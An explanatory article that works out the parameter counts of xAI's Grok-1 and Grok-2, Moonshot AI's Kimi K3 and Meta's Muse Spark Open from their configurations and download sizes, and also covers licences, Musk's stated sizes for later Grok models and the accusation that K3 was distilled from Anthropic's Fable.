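Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, xAI has published weights from the line of models behind its own chatbot, Grok. The company, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok-2 in August 2025. Before the releases, one published guess from outside the company put Grok-1 far below its actual size, and another put Grok-2 at more than twice its actual size.

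### Guesses about Grok-1

When xAI announced its Grok chatbot in November 2023, it said the chatbot ran on Grok-1 but gave a size only for Grok-0, a prototype with 33 billion parameters. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for machine-learning engineers, described the size of Grok-1 as unclear in *xAI Launches Grok, a New LLM with Real-Time Knowledge*.

The news site DailyAI tried to estimate Grok-1's size. xAI had reported that Grok-1 beat every other model "in its compute class" and lost only to models trained with far more data and computation. DailyAI took GPT-3.5 to have 175 billion parameters and assumed that Grok-1 had fewer, though probably more than the prototype's 33 billion. Grok-1's true total is about 80% above 175 billion.

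The 175 billion figure was itself unconfirmed. The bigger problem was that a model's compute class depends on its active parameters, not its total. Grok-1 has about 84 billion active parameters, well within DailyAI's range. DailyAI had made a fair estimate of the active count but took it for the total, because nobody outside xAI knew that Grok-1 was a mixture-of-experts model.

### What xAI released in March 2024

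xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), dated 17 March, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, 25% of which are active for any one token. Synthedia, in *X.ai's Grok-1 Model is Officially Open-Source and Larger Than Expected*, pointed out that this was more than four times the size of Meta's largest Llama 2 model. Musk had just sued OpenAI for breaking its founding agreements, and critics had been pointing out that xAI's models were closed too.

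The published checkpoint is the raw base model from the end of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model only learns to continue text. xAI finished that stage in October 2023 and did not fine-tune the released version for dialogue or anything else. It trained the chatbot's version further, and according to Weights & Biases, it used feedback from people and from early Grok-0 models to do so. Synthedia noted that a company building a rival chatbot from the download would have had to do that extra training itself.

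Fine-tuning normally adds no weights, so the chatbot of November 2023 almost certainly had the same number of parameters as the released base model. The release doesn't show which model the chatbot was using by March 2024, after five more months of work at xAI.

The release also doesn't give the training compute. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, noted that xAI disclosed little about the training data, describing it only as a large amount of text. With 84 billion active parameters, each trillion tokens of training takes about 5 × 10²³ operations, more than GPT-3's entire training took. The number of tokens xAI used is unknown.

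### Counting the parameters of Grok-1

xAI's *grok-1* folder on Hugging Face lacks the configuration file that most releases include. It has the checkpoint, a README and a short file named RELEASE, so the model's dimensions have to come from the README and the code that xAI published on GitHub.

xAI's README lists 64 layers, a hidden dimension of 6,144 and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. Each layer has 8 experts, and each token uses 2 of them. Attention has 48 heads for queries and 8 for keys and values. The model compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and then mixes their values. Six query heads share each set of keys and values, which saves memory. Glenn Lockwood's notes on the release give the width of a head as 128, which is consistent with the hidden dimension because 48 × 128 is 6,144. The key and value matrices therefore have a width of 8 × 128, or 1,024.

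The remaining input is the width of an expert, which the README leaves out. *【马斯克开源GROK-1模型】意味着什么*, a Chinese blog post about what the release means, reprints the file that defines the model. The code multiplies the hidden dimension by a "widening factor", takes two thirds of the result and rounds up to a multiple of eight:

Expert width = 6,144 × factor × 2 ÷ 3

The factor is 4 by default, but a separate script can set another value when it loads the model. A factor of 4 would make each expert 16,384 wide and the whole model 161 billion parameters, about half the 314 billion that xAI states. A factor of 7 would give 277 billion, 8 would give 316 billion and 9 would give 354 billion. Only 8 gives a total close to xAI's figure, so each expert must be 32,768 wide.

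This count uses xAI's stated size to fix one of the inputs, so it is less independent than it looks. But designers normally choose whole numbers for that input, and each step changes the total by 39 billion parameters, so the stated size can only be used to choose the right step. It is still a real test to check whether the full count then falls within a billion or two of the stated size.

The code shows that each expert has three matrices, none with a bias (a small extra vector that some designs add). Each layer has four scaling vectors, and there is one more at the end. The input and output share one vocabulary table, where the standard formula counts two.

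| Part of Grok-1 | Calculation | Total (billions) | Active (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary table | 131,072 × 6,144 | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| Attention | 64 × (2 × 6,144² + 2 × 6,144 × 1,024) | 5.637 | 5.637 |
| Experts | 64 × (8 or 2) × 3 × 6,144 × 32,768 | 309.238 | 77.309 |
| Routers and scaling vectors | 64 × 8 × 6,144 + 257 × 6,144 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Whole model | | 315.685 | 83.757 |

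Grok-1's exact total is 315,684,820,992 parameters, 0.5% more than xAI's figure of 314 billion. xAI has not explained its rounding. The count without the vocabulary table is 314.9 billion, so the company may have excluded the table, as some researchers do, and rounded down. PromptLayer's *Grok-1-GGUF*, which describes a converted copy of the model, lists 316 billion.

The claimed 25% share of active weights is also slightly low. Each token uses two of the eight experts, or 25% of the expert weights, but it also passes through all of the attention matrices, which raises the active share to 26.5%. A quarter of 314 billion would be 78.5 billion active parameters, about 5 billion too few.

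#### Checking against the download

Willison reports that the download is 318.24 gigabytes, and Lockwood reports that it comes in 770 pieces, with each parameter stored in 8 bits, or one byte. At that size, the counted parameters would take up 315.7 gigabytes, 2.6 gigabytes less than the files do.

The code suggests that most of the extra comes from the vocabulary table. xAI's program multiplies the 8-bit numbers in the attention and expert matrices by scaling factors to recover their original range. It has no such step for the vocabulary table, so xAI must have left the table uncompressed. The code declares the table's entries as 32-bit numbers. If xAI stored them that way, the table takes 3.2 gigabytes instead of 0.8, and the predicted total rises to 318.1 gigabytes. The scaling factors could easily account for the remaining tenth of a gigabyte.

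The parameter counts from the README, the code and the file size agree to within a fraction of a percent. These are different kinds of evidence, so an error in one would have shown up as a mismatch with the others.

#### Active parameters depend on the program too

A model's files show how many parameters it has in total, but the active count also depends on the program that runs it. xAI's example program puts every token through all eight experts in a layer, then discards the outputs it doesn't need. The README warns that this part of the code is inefficient and says xAI chose the method so that people could check the model's correctness without special low-level software. In a speed test of that program, the model would behave as if it were dense. The figure of 84 billion active parameters reflects the arithmetic that the design requires, which a well-written program would approach.

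### Grok-2: smaller in total, larger per token

In August 2025 xAI published a second model. Musk called it Grok 2.5, as does Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. xAI's model card, *Grok 2*, calls it Grok 2 and describes it as "trained and used at xAI in 2024". Unlike the first release, it had been post-trained, so users can chat with it straight away if they use the right chat format. Neither name identifies which of the versions customers used in 2024 the files contain.

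xAI's card gives instructions for running the model and almost nothing else. It puts the download at about 500 gigabytes in 42 files and does not state a parameter count. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* (2026) found no base weights, no training code and no information about the training data. The widely quoted size of about 270 billion parameters therefore comes from outsiders who worked it out from the files.

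A third party posted a copy of the configuration file on Hugging Face, and it contains every number needed to repeat the calculation. The model again has 64 layers, 8 experts per layer with 2 used per token, 8 key-value heads of width 128 and a vocabulary of 131,072. The hidden dimension has increased to 8,192 and the number of query heads to 64, while the width of each expert has decreased to 16,384.

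The `residual_moe` setting marks a change in design, giving every layer an ordinary feed-forward network of width 32,768 alongside the experts. Every token passes through its layer's shared network as well as the two experts the router chooses. Leaving these networks out would undercount the model by more than 50 billion parameters.

| Part of Grok-2 | Calculation | Total (billions) | Active (billions) |
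|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary tables | 2 × 131,072 × 8,192 | 2.147 | 2.147 |
| Attention | 64 × (2 × 8,192² + 2 × 8,192 × 1,024) | 9.664 | 9.664 |
| Shared networks | 64 × 3 × 8,192 × 32,768 | 51.540 | 51.540 |
| Experts | 64 × (8 or 2) × 3 × 8,192 × 16,384 | 206.158 | 51.540 |
| Routers and scaling vectors | 64 × 8 × 8,192 + 257 × 8,192 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Whole model | | 269.515 | 114.897 |

The total comes to 269,515,497,472. *Parameter Scale of Grok-2*, a post by kimjohn on the model's discussion page, gives exactly the same number. The post's breakdown is less reliable. It lists 137,363,456 attention parameters per layer, where the same multiplication yields 150,994,944, and it omits the routers. Its lines add up to 268.6 billion, almost a billion short of the post's total. Most likely kimjohn read the total off the files and wrote the breakdown afterwards. The post's active count,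 115.02 billion, is about 0.1% too high.

Some people quote 268 billion parameters. A single vocabulary table, as in Grok-1, would bring the sum to 268.4 billion, which probably explains the difference. But kimjohn lists separate input and output tables by name, and the model's listing on Dell's section of Hugging Face also gives 269.5 billion, so the model more likely has two tables.

The file size is also consistent with the parameter count. The configuration file specifies 16-bit numbers, so the weights should take 539 gigabytes, or 502 GiB, which fits xAI's "approximately 500 GB". xAI also recommends running the model in 8 bits on eight chips with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. At 8 bits, the weights should take 269.5 gigabytes, or about 34 per chip, which leaves some room for the text that the model is working on.

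xAI saved the weights already divided for those eight chips, so each expert is stored as eight slices, each with a width of 2,048. Adding up every slice gives the right total, but mistaking 2,048 for the full width of an expert would put the whole model at 89 billion parameters.

#### What the smaller total means

Grok-2 has 15% fewer parameters than Grok-1 but uses 37% more of them for each token. The shared networks account for most of that increase. At equal precision, Grok-2 therefore needs less memory than Grok-1 but more arithmetic per token.

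Grok-2 has fewer parameters than Grok-1, but its download is larger, at 539 gigabytes compared with 318, because xAI published Grok-1 in 8 bits and Grok-2 in 16.

The output-score method that Carlini and Finlayson used on OpenAI's models would have erred in the same direction. It would have found a hidden dimension of 6,144 for Grok-1 and 8,192 for Grok-2. With 64 layers, the formula for a dense model then gives 29 billion and 52 billion parameters, which suggests that Grok-2 was nearly twice as big. The same formula gave roughly the active count for gpt-oss, but it gives less than half the active count for the two Grok models because their experts are much wider than it assumes. Even a correct hidden dimension is a poor guide to the active count unless the width of the experts is known.

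Grok-2 has fewer total parameters than Grok-1, so new versions in a series don't always have more parameters than earlier ones. The smaller total is not enough to show that Grok-2 improved through better data and methods. The active parameter count rose by more than a third, and if xAI also trained Grok-2 on several times as much text, ordinary scaling could explain a good part of the improvement. xAI has not published the number of training tokens for either model.

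That assumption was common, and it may explain the only easily found earlier estimate of Grok-2's size. On his LifeArchitect page *Grok*, Alan Thompson estimated that the model had about 600 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. His parameter count is 2.2 times the true figure. The error in an estimate of training compute would have been larger. For 15 trillion tokens, a dense model with 600 billion parameters would need 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations, while Grok-2's true active parameter count gives 1.0 × 10²⁵. According to the page, Apple used the site as its main source for model sizes in a 2024 paper. If so, guesses like this one have been used in research that needed accurate figures.

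### From Apache 2.0 to xAI's own licence

xAI released the weights and code of Grok-1 under Apache 2.0, the same licence that OpenAI later chose for gpt-oss. It lets anyone use, change and sell the material, including in competing products, as long as they pass on the licence and copyright notices and state what they changed. It does not give them any rights to xAI's trademarks, and xAI cannot revoke it. As Synthedia pointed out, it covers only this release and gives nobody a claim to later models with the Grok name.

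xAI wrote its own licence for Grok 2. Rosselli's *Grok 2 (Quantized GGUF)*, a compressed copy of the model, includes the first version, the Grok 2 Community License Agreement of 23 August 2025. xAI (2025) revised it on 4 November and renamed it the xAI Community License Agreement. The revision names only Grok 2, but xAI can apply it to whatever it designates, so Grok 3 could be released under the same terms.

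The November version allows research and non-commercial use. Companies may use the model commercially only if they and all their affiliates follow xAI's acceptable use policy. Nobody may use the model, or text it generates, to train or improve another general-purpose AI model, but fine-tuning Grok itself is allowed. Products that include the model must display the words "Powered by xAI".

The agreement is also revocable. It ends at once if the user breaks its terms, and it ends if the user sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, unless the suit responds to one the other side filed first. The user must then delete every copy. An author who downloaded Grok-2, found passages of their novel in its output and sued would lose the right to run the model that produced the evidence.

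The agreement contradicts itself about the use of generated text. The clause on restrictions bans using outputs to train other models, but a later clause on ownership states that the agreement places no restrictions on any use of outputs. A developer who wanted to train on Grok-2's answers could not be sure which clause a court in Tarrant County, Texas, would follow.

The European Open Source AI Index notes that the Open Source Initiative does not recognise this licence. Counting parameters is research under either licence, though, so both are equally useful for determining model size. The result would still be known if the licence were later revoked.

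### Grok 3 and the sizes no file has tested

xAI announced a general policy on older models when it launched Grok 3 in February 2025. According to the Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk claims new Grok-3 model outperforms OpenAI and Google rivals*, the company planned to publish earlier versions once the latest one was fully mature, which Musk expected to take a few months. Grok-2 followed after six. At that point, Outlook Business reported, Musk promised to release Grok 3 in about six months, which would have been late February 2026.

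Shortly before that date, someone on X asked Musk whether Grok 3 would be released openly, and he answered "Yes". LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) took this to mean the release would come soon, but the reply it quotes gives no date. As of December 2026, there is no clear evidence that xAI has published the weights, although it is not firmly established that it hasn't.

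In the meantime, the only figures for Grok 3 and its successors are Musk's. In November 2025 he told an investment conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, which the IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* described as double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. That puts both of those models at 3 trillion, or eleven times the size of Grok-2. In 2026 he set out a more detailed plan, which MindStudio, a company that sells software for building AI applications, summarised on its blog:

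| Model | Parameters, according to Musk | When he gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 3 trillion | November 2025 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.5 trillion | 2026 |
| Grok 4.4 | 1 trillion | 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | 2026 |
| Grok 5 | 6 trillion | November 2025 |
| Grok 5, two variants | 6 trillion and 10 trillion | 2026 |

By the table's figures, Grok 4.3 would have a sixth as many parameters as Grok 4, despite its higher version number. The two figures are of the same kind unless Musk changed measures partway through the 2026 plan, because the plan repeats the 6 trillion for Grok 5 that he had compared in November with the 3 trillion of Grok 3 and Grok 4. If he did change measures, the 0.5 trillion for Grok 4.3 could be its active count and the 3 trillion for Grok 4 a total. A model with 3 trillion parameters, 0.5 trillion of them active, would be quite ordinary.

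More likely, xAI trained a new, much smaller model, which would be cheaper to serve, and continued the version numbering. xAI had already cut the total from one generation to the next with Grok-2, though only by 15%. One of the figures could also be wrong.

Musk's other claim about Grok 3 is a weak check on the 3-trillion-parameter figure. At the launch he said that Grok 3 had "more than 10 times" the compute of its predecessor. He may have meant the number of chips, but if he meant training compute, the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens must have gone up about tenfold. A 3-trillion-parameter model with the same active share as Grok-2 would have 1.3 trillion active parameters, eleven times as many as Grok-2, and xAI would have needed slightly less text than for Grok-2. With the active share of gpt-oss-120b, it would have only about 130 billion, and xAI would have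 needed almost nine times as much text as for Grok-2. Either is possible, so the compute claim is consistent with 3 trillion parameters and with many other sizes.

The figures for Grok 5 are weaker evidence than the rest because they describe a plan. In November 2025 Musk said the model was in training and due in early 2026. The later plan still listed it as a future model and added a 10-trillion-parameter variant. Musk was also speaking to investors, who might well take a larger number as a sign of progress.

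xAI has so far stated a size and let people check it only once, for Grok-1, and it did so on the day it published the files, when a false number would have been caught within hours. Its accuracy there is little reason to trust a number that Musk gives for a closed model. The Grok 3 weights would be the first real test. Nobody would even need to open them to get a rough answer, since 3 trillion parameters take up 6 terabytes at 16 bits each, and 1.5 terabytes at 4 bits, which is still nearly three times the size of the Grok-2 download.

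## Kimi K3: a stated size checked eleven days later

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI opened its new model, Kimi K3, to users, said the model had 2.8 trillion parameters and promised to release the weights by 27 July. It met the deadline, so outsiders could check the stated size, which is close to the one Musk gave for Grok 3.

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), also said that K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, accepts up to a million tokens of text at once, and stores weights in MXFP4, the roughly four-bit format that OpenAI used for gpt-oss. But the post left out the number of layers, the dimensions and the active parameter count, so nobody could calculate the model's size from them. Timing the service didn't help much either, because the reported speeds differed. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists an output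 speed of 32.9 tokens a second for K3, while *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives 62.0. On 25 July, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page still had a countdown and no files.

For eleven days, Moonshot's own statement was the only evidence that Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters. But as with Grok-1, the company had little reason to exaggerate, because anyone would be able to count the parameters once the weights were released.

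Outsiders estimated the active count in the meantime, but their figures were too low by a factor of two. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* put it at 50 billion, and a preview by hfviewer (2026), a site that diagrams model architectures, put the active share at 1.8%. Both figures come from applying 16/896, the share of experts each token uses, to the whole model. xAI's 25% for Grok-1 came from the same shortcut and was only about 6% too low. The error is larger for K3 because each token uses such a small share of the experts that the parts every token passes through, mainly attention, contain more parameters than the chosen experts.

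### Counting K3 from its configuration

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, came with the weights and lists 104 billion active parameters, 93 layers and a hidden dimension of 7,168. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the same total and active counts. Outside notes by Diogenes / Oratis on the full report, also titled *Kimi K3*, give more precise figures of 2.78 trillion total and 104.2 billion active parameters.

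The standard counting formula greatly overestimates K3's size. With a hidden dimension of 7,168 and experts of width 3,072, it gives 5.4 trillion parameters for the experts alone. K3 uses a design that *LatentMoE* (2026) introduced in January. A matrix compresses each token's vector, the experts work on the shorter version, and another matrix expands their combined output. K3 compresses from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, which halves the size of every expert and lets a designer include more experts for the same number of parameters.

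SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* page lists the remaining settings from the configuration file. In every layer except the first, two shared experts process every token at the full width of 7,168. The first layer has no experts, only an ordinary feed-forward network of width 33,792.

K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) in 69 layers. KDA keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it with each token, whereas ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. The other 24 layers use Gated MLA, a version of ordinary attention that stores keys and values in compressed form. KDA saves memory on long texts, but a KDA layer has about 444 million attention parameters, compared with about 232 million in a Gated MLA layer.

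| Part of K3 | Calculation | Total (billions) | Active (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 92 × (896 or 16) × 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 | 2,722.7 | 48.6 |
| Compression matrices | 92 × 2 × 7,168 × 3,584 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Shared experts | 92 × 2 × 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Attention | 69 × 0.444 + 24 × 0.232 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| First layer's network | 3 × 7,168 × 33,792 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Routers | 92 × 7,168 × 896 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
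| Vocabulary tables | (2 or 1) × 163,840 × 7,168 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Vision encoder | Moonshot's figure | 0.4 | not counted |
| Whole model | | about 2,780 | about 104.2 |

Both sums match the report. The active count matches only if we include the output vocabulary table and leave out the input table, as OpenAI also does. The attention row assumes that the gate in a Gated MLA layer is a full-sized matrix, like the one in a KDA layer. Without those gates the active count would be about 102 billion, so the assumption is probably correct.

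Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports a download of 1.56 terabytes, which is more than the 1.4 terabytes that 2.8 trillion parameters would take at four bits each. Most of the difference comes from MXFP4's scaling factors, which raise storage for the routed experts to 4.25 bits per weight, or 1,446 gigabytes in total. If Moonshot stored the other 57 billion parameters at 16 bits, they take another 114 gigabytes, bringing the total to 1.56 terabytes.

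### What the announcement had left out

According to SemiAnalysis, Kimi K3's configuration exempts attention, the shared experts, the first layer's network and the output table from the 4-bit MXFP4 format. These parts contain only about 2% of the parameters, but every token uses them. The description "MXFP4 weights" therefore applies to nearly all of the file but only about half of the computation.

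Some of K3's design was predictable from Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter experiment that Moonshot released in 2025. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, found that the two models have the same number of shared experts and the same three-to-one mix of KDA and full attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports from the configuration that K3 uses full attention in every fourth layer and again in the last, as Kimi Linear does. But Chen and colleagues also found that the gate on a KDA layer's output, which is a product of two thin matrices in Kimi Linear, is one full matrix in K3. Across 69 layers that adds about 6 billion parameters, so someone who had scaled up the older design perfectly would still have put the active count near 98 billion.

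Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3 has no positional embeddings in any layer. Most transformers rely on them to represent the order of the tokens. He believes K3 is the first model near the frontier to do without them entirely.

The files even contain a few numbers that K3 never uses. K3 has a feature called attention residuals, which lets a layer draw selectively on earlier parts of the stack, using a learned vector called a query. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) counted 187 of these queries in the checkpoint, two for each layer and one for the final output. The first goes unused because the first layer has only one source to draw on. It is 7,168 numbers long, a negligible share of a model this size.

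SemiAnalysis also found that K3 has no multi-token prediction layers, which some models use to guess several tokens ahead and save time. According to Diogenes / Oratis, Moonshot trained a separate draft model to do the guessing. The draft model's parameters would be in addition to the 2.78 trillion.

The discrepancies are small. The model card lists K3's inputs as text and images in one place, and adds video in another. *Kimi K3*, by the developers of SGLang, software for running models, describes 93 layers in 8 blocks of 12. Eight full blocks would make 96 layers, so the last block must have nine. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* dates the weights to 26 July instead of 27 July, which may only reflect a difference in time zones.

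Moonshot's two tables of test results also differ. On Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, K3 scored 73.2 in the launch post and 76.5 on the model card. Its score on APEX-Agents rose from 37.6 to 41.0. All five rivals' scores on both tests stayed the same. Moonshot may have rerun the tests with different settings, or it may have kept training K3 and published a slightly later checkpoint than the one it launched. Neither would change the parameter count.

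Moonshot also claimed in the launch post that K3's design and training recipe had improved "scaling efficiency" about 2.5 times over its previous generation, Kimi K2. This can't be confirmed from the weights, because testing it would require training both designs at several sizes.

### The accusation that K3 learned from Fable

On 22 July, five days before K3's weights were released, the US government accused Moonshot of building the model partly by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, then Anthropic's most capable available model. He described an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing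 from Anthropic's Fable* reports that he also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with advanced Nvidia chips and using them in Thailand, and that the Treasury Secretary was considering sanctions. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the comments "entirely unfounded". Moonshot did not immediately respond.

The main objection to the distillation accusation is the timing. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) gives Fable's release date as 1 July, 15 days before K3 came out, and mentions doubts that large-scale distillation was possible in that time. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator who says Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May. If so, Fable can't have shaped most of K3's training.

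The objection is weaker than it looks, though. The Standard mentions that the US government had abruptly withdrawn Fable about a month before K3's launch, so Fable must have been available for a while before 1 July. A developer can also finish the expensive pre-training first and add another model's answers in the last weeks, and a model under internal evaluation in April can still go through more training in June. The dates make it very unlikely that Fable was the source of K3's general ability, but K3 could still have been trained on Fable's answers late in its development.

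The public evidence comes from K3's answers. The Insider's Russian report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a screenshot in which K3 introduces itself as Claude, the name of Anthropic's model family. It also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, found that K3 did this in a significant share of its answers. In February, Anthropic had said that fake accounts linked to Moonshot had more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. Together, these reports make it fairly likely that K3's training data included text from some Claude model. They don't point to Fable in particular, since earlier Claude models also call themselves Claude, including in many transcripts posted online.

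The Insider suggested that the weights might clear up where K3 came from. They would show whether Moonshot had copied another model's weights if both sets were available, because matrices that match almost exactly can't be a coincidence. Distillation leaves no such match, since only text passes from one model to the other and the student can have any architecture. The public also has no Fable weights to compare with K3's. Nor can the weights show which chips Moonshot used, because any hardware could have produced the same numbers.

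The weights do make better tests of the answers possible. Researchers can repeat Greenblatt's experiment on a fixed copy of K3, without any hidden instructions that Moonshot's service might add. They can also calculate the probability that K3 assigns to each word of a text. If Anthropic kept records of the suspicious accounts, it could compare K3's probabilities for the answers Fable sent to those accounts with its probabilities for a matching set of Fable's answers that nobody outside Anthropic had seen. Clearly higher probabilities for the first set would be strong evidence that Moonshot trained on those answers. Similar probabilities would prove little, because Moonshot could have rewritten the answers or trained K3 further until the traces faded.

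Moonshot's own report also describes a kind of distillation. According to Diogenes / Oratis, the company trained nine specialists for different domains and levels of reasoning effort, then used several teachers at once to train the final model. This is a common way to merge a company's own models and is not evidence that Moonshot copied anyone else's.

### What K3 implies about closed models

The accusation also affects what we can infer from K3's size. Developers often distil a large model into a smaller one that keeps much of its ability. If K3 did learn from Fable, it may perform well for its size because it learned from a bigger model, and its 2.8 trillion parameters would be a poor guide to how many Fable needed.

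K3 performs close to the best closed models of its time. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, gives the scores on an index of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis: 59.9 for Fable 5, 58.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 57.1 for K3 and 55.7 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. If K3 was developed without using Fable, then 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, are enough to score 57. This doesn't show how many parameters the other three models have. Opus 4.8 could be larger than K3 despite its lower score, if Anthropic trained it with less efficient methods or on less text.

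Moonshot says it cut the training compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 between two generations of its own models. If two developers differed by that much, their models could perform equally well and still differ in size. Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens, and developers tend to increase the two together. The less efficient developer's model would therefore have about 1.6 times as many active parameters (the square root of 2.5). The efficiency gap between two companies could be wider than the one Moonshot reports between its own models.

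As with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the total parameter count is even harder to infer. If 104 billion parameters are active, the total would be about 2.4 trillion at gpt-oss-120b's ratio of total to active parameters, but about 244 billion at Grok-2's. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* compares K3 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Moonshot published the weights of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, in November. It still has 93 layers, and Raschka says the main attention change is in 24 of them.

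Individual tests give conflicting evidence about which model is bigger. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Opus 4.8 beats K3 by 49.8 to 43.5 without tools, which suggests Opus 4.8 is bigger if knowledge grows with size. But K3 wins by 51.0 to 39.1 on WorldVQA, which asks about pictures. Both sets of scores come from Moonshot's model card, and differences in training data could explain either result.

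Prices are no better as a guide to size. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* puts the cost of running the Artificial Analysis tests at $0.95 per task for K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens a model writes and how much profit its developer takes, so these figures don't establish that Sol is about K3's size or that Fable is nearly three times bigger. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that Moonshot didn't price K3 as a cheap substitute. K3's price may therefore be well above what it costs to serve.

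A second open model of this size would at least show that K3 is not a fluke. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba introduced a preview of Qwen3.8-Max, which it said had 2.4 trillion parameters and trailed only Fable 5. Alibaba promised to publish the weights, but it is not clear whether it has. Until outsiders can count the parameters, both the model's size and the idea that 2.4 trillion parameters are enough for that performance rest on Alibaba's word.

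## Muse Spark: a closed model released in altered form

Moonshot released K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, whereas Meta kept Muse Spark closed for six months before publishing any weights. The version Meta then published, Muse Spark Open, had received extra training. Anyone can count its parameters, but whether that count also applies to the closed model depends on how the two are related, which outsiders have had to infer.

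### From Muse Spark to Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Meta set up in 2025. Meta had published the weights of its earlier Llama models, but Quartz (2026) reported that the company was withholding Muse Spark's architecture and code and hoped to open future versions. Most of the release dates below come from *Muse Spark*, a page by Mixpeek, which sells search tools for media files.

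| Date in 2026 | Release | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed, used in the Meta AI chatbot |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, first version offered to developers |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed, released with a coding agent called Muse Code |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open weights, 30 billion parameters |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |
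| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open weights, 816 billion parameters, 42 billion active |

The entry for Muse Wonder comes from *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), which says only that Meta unveiled it a few days before Muse Spark Open.

When Meta released Muse Glimmer, it also promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within the next few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta took more than nine weeks to release the weights. By then it had replaced 1.2 with 1.3, and the open model's name had no version number.

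### Counting Muse Spark Open

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the released model as having 62 layers, a hidden dimension of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens. Each layer has 256 experts, and each token uses 8 of them. In 46 of the layers, attention is limited to a window of recent tokens, while the other 16 attend to the whole text.

Like K3, the model compresses each token's vector before the experts process it, here from 8,192 numbers to 4,096. Raschka explains elsewhere that the router still receives the full vector and that the model has no shared experts. Each expert has the usual three matrices.

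The count requires two more widths, which can both be calculated from the figures above. The first is the width of the keys and values in attention. Raschka puts the memory for storing them at 248 KiB per token, with 16 bits for each number. Divided among 62 layers, that is 4 KiB, or 2,048 numbers, per layer. Half are keys and half are values, so each has a width of 1,024.

The second is the width of an expert. The total and active counts differ almost entirely by the 248 experts in each layer that a token doesn't use. If h is the width of an expert, then

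816 billion − 42 billion = 62 × 248 × 3 × 4,096 × h

This gives an h of about 4,096.5. Because Meta rounded both counts, h could be anywhere from 4,091 to 4,102. Designers choose widths that suit the hardware, usually multiples of 128, and 4,096 is the only multiple of 128 in that range. Invented parameter counts would give a width this close to a multiple of 128 only about one time in twelve, so the result is some evidence that Meta's figures are right.

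| Part of Muse Spark Open | Calculation | Total (billions) | Active (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62 × (256 or 8) × 3 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 798.9 | 25.0 |
| Compression matrices | 62 × 2 × 8,192 × 4,096 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Attention | 62 × (2 × 8,192² + 2 × 8,192 × 1,024) | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Routers | 62 × 8,192 × 256 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Vocabulary tables | 2 × 202,048 × 8,192 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Whole model | | 815.8 | 41.9 |

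Both sums round to Meta's figures. The difference between them had to match because the width of the experts was calculated from it. The remaining parts also come to the right size, although this was not guaranteed.

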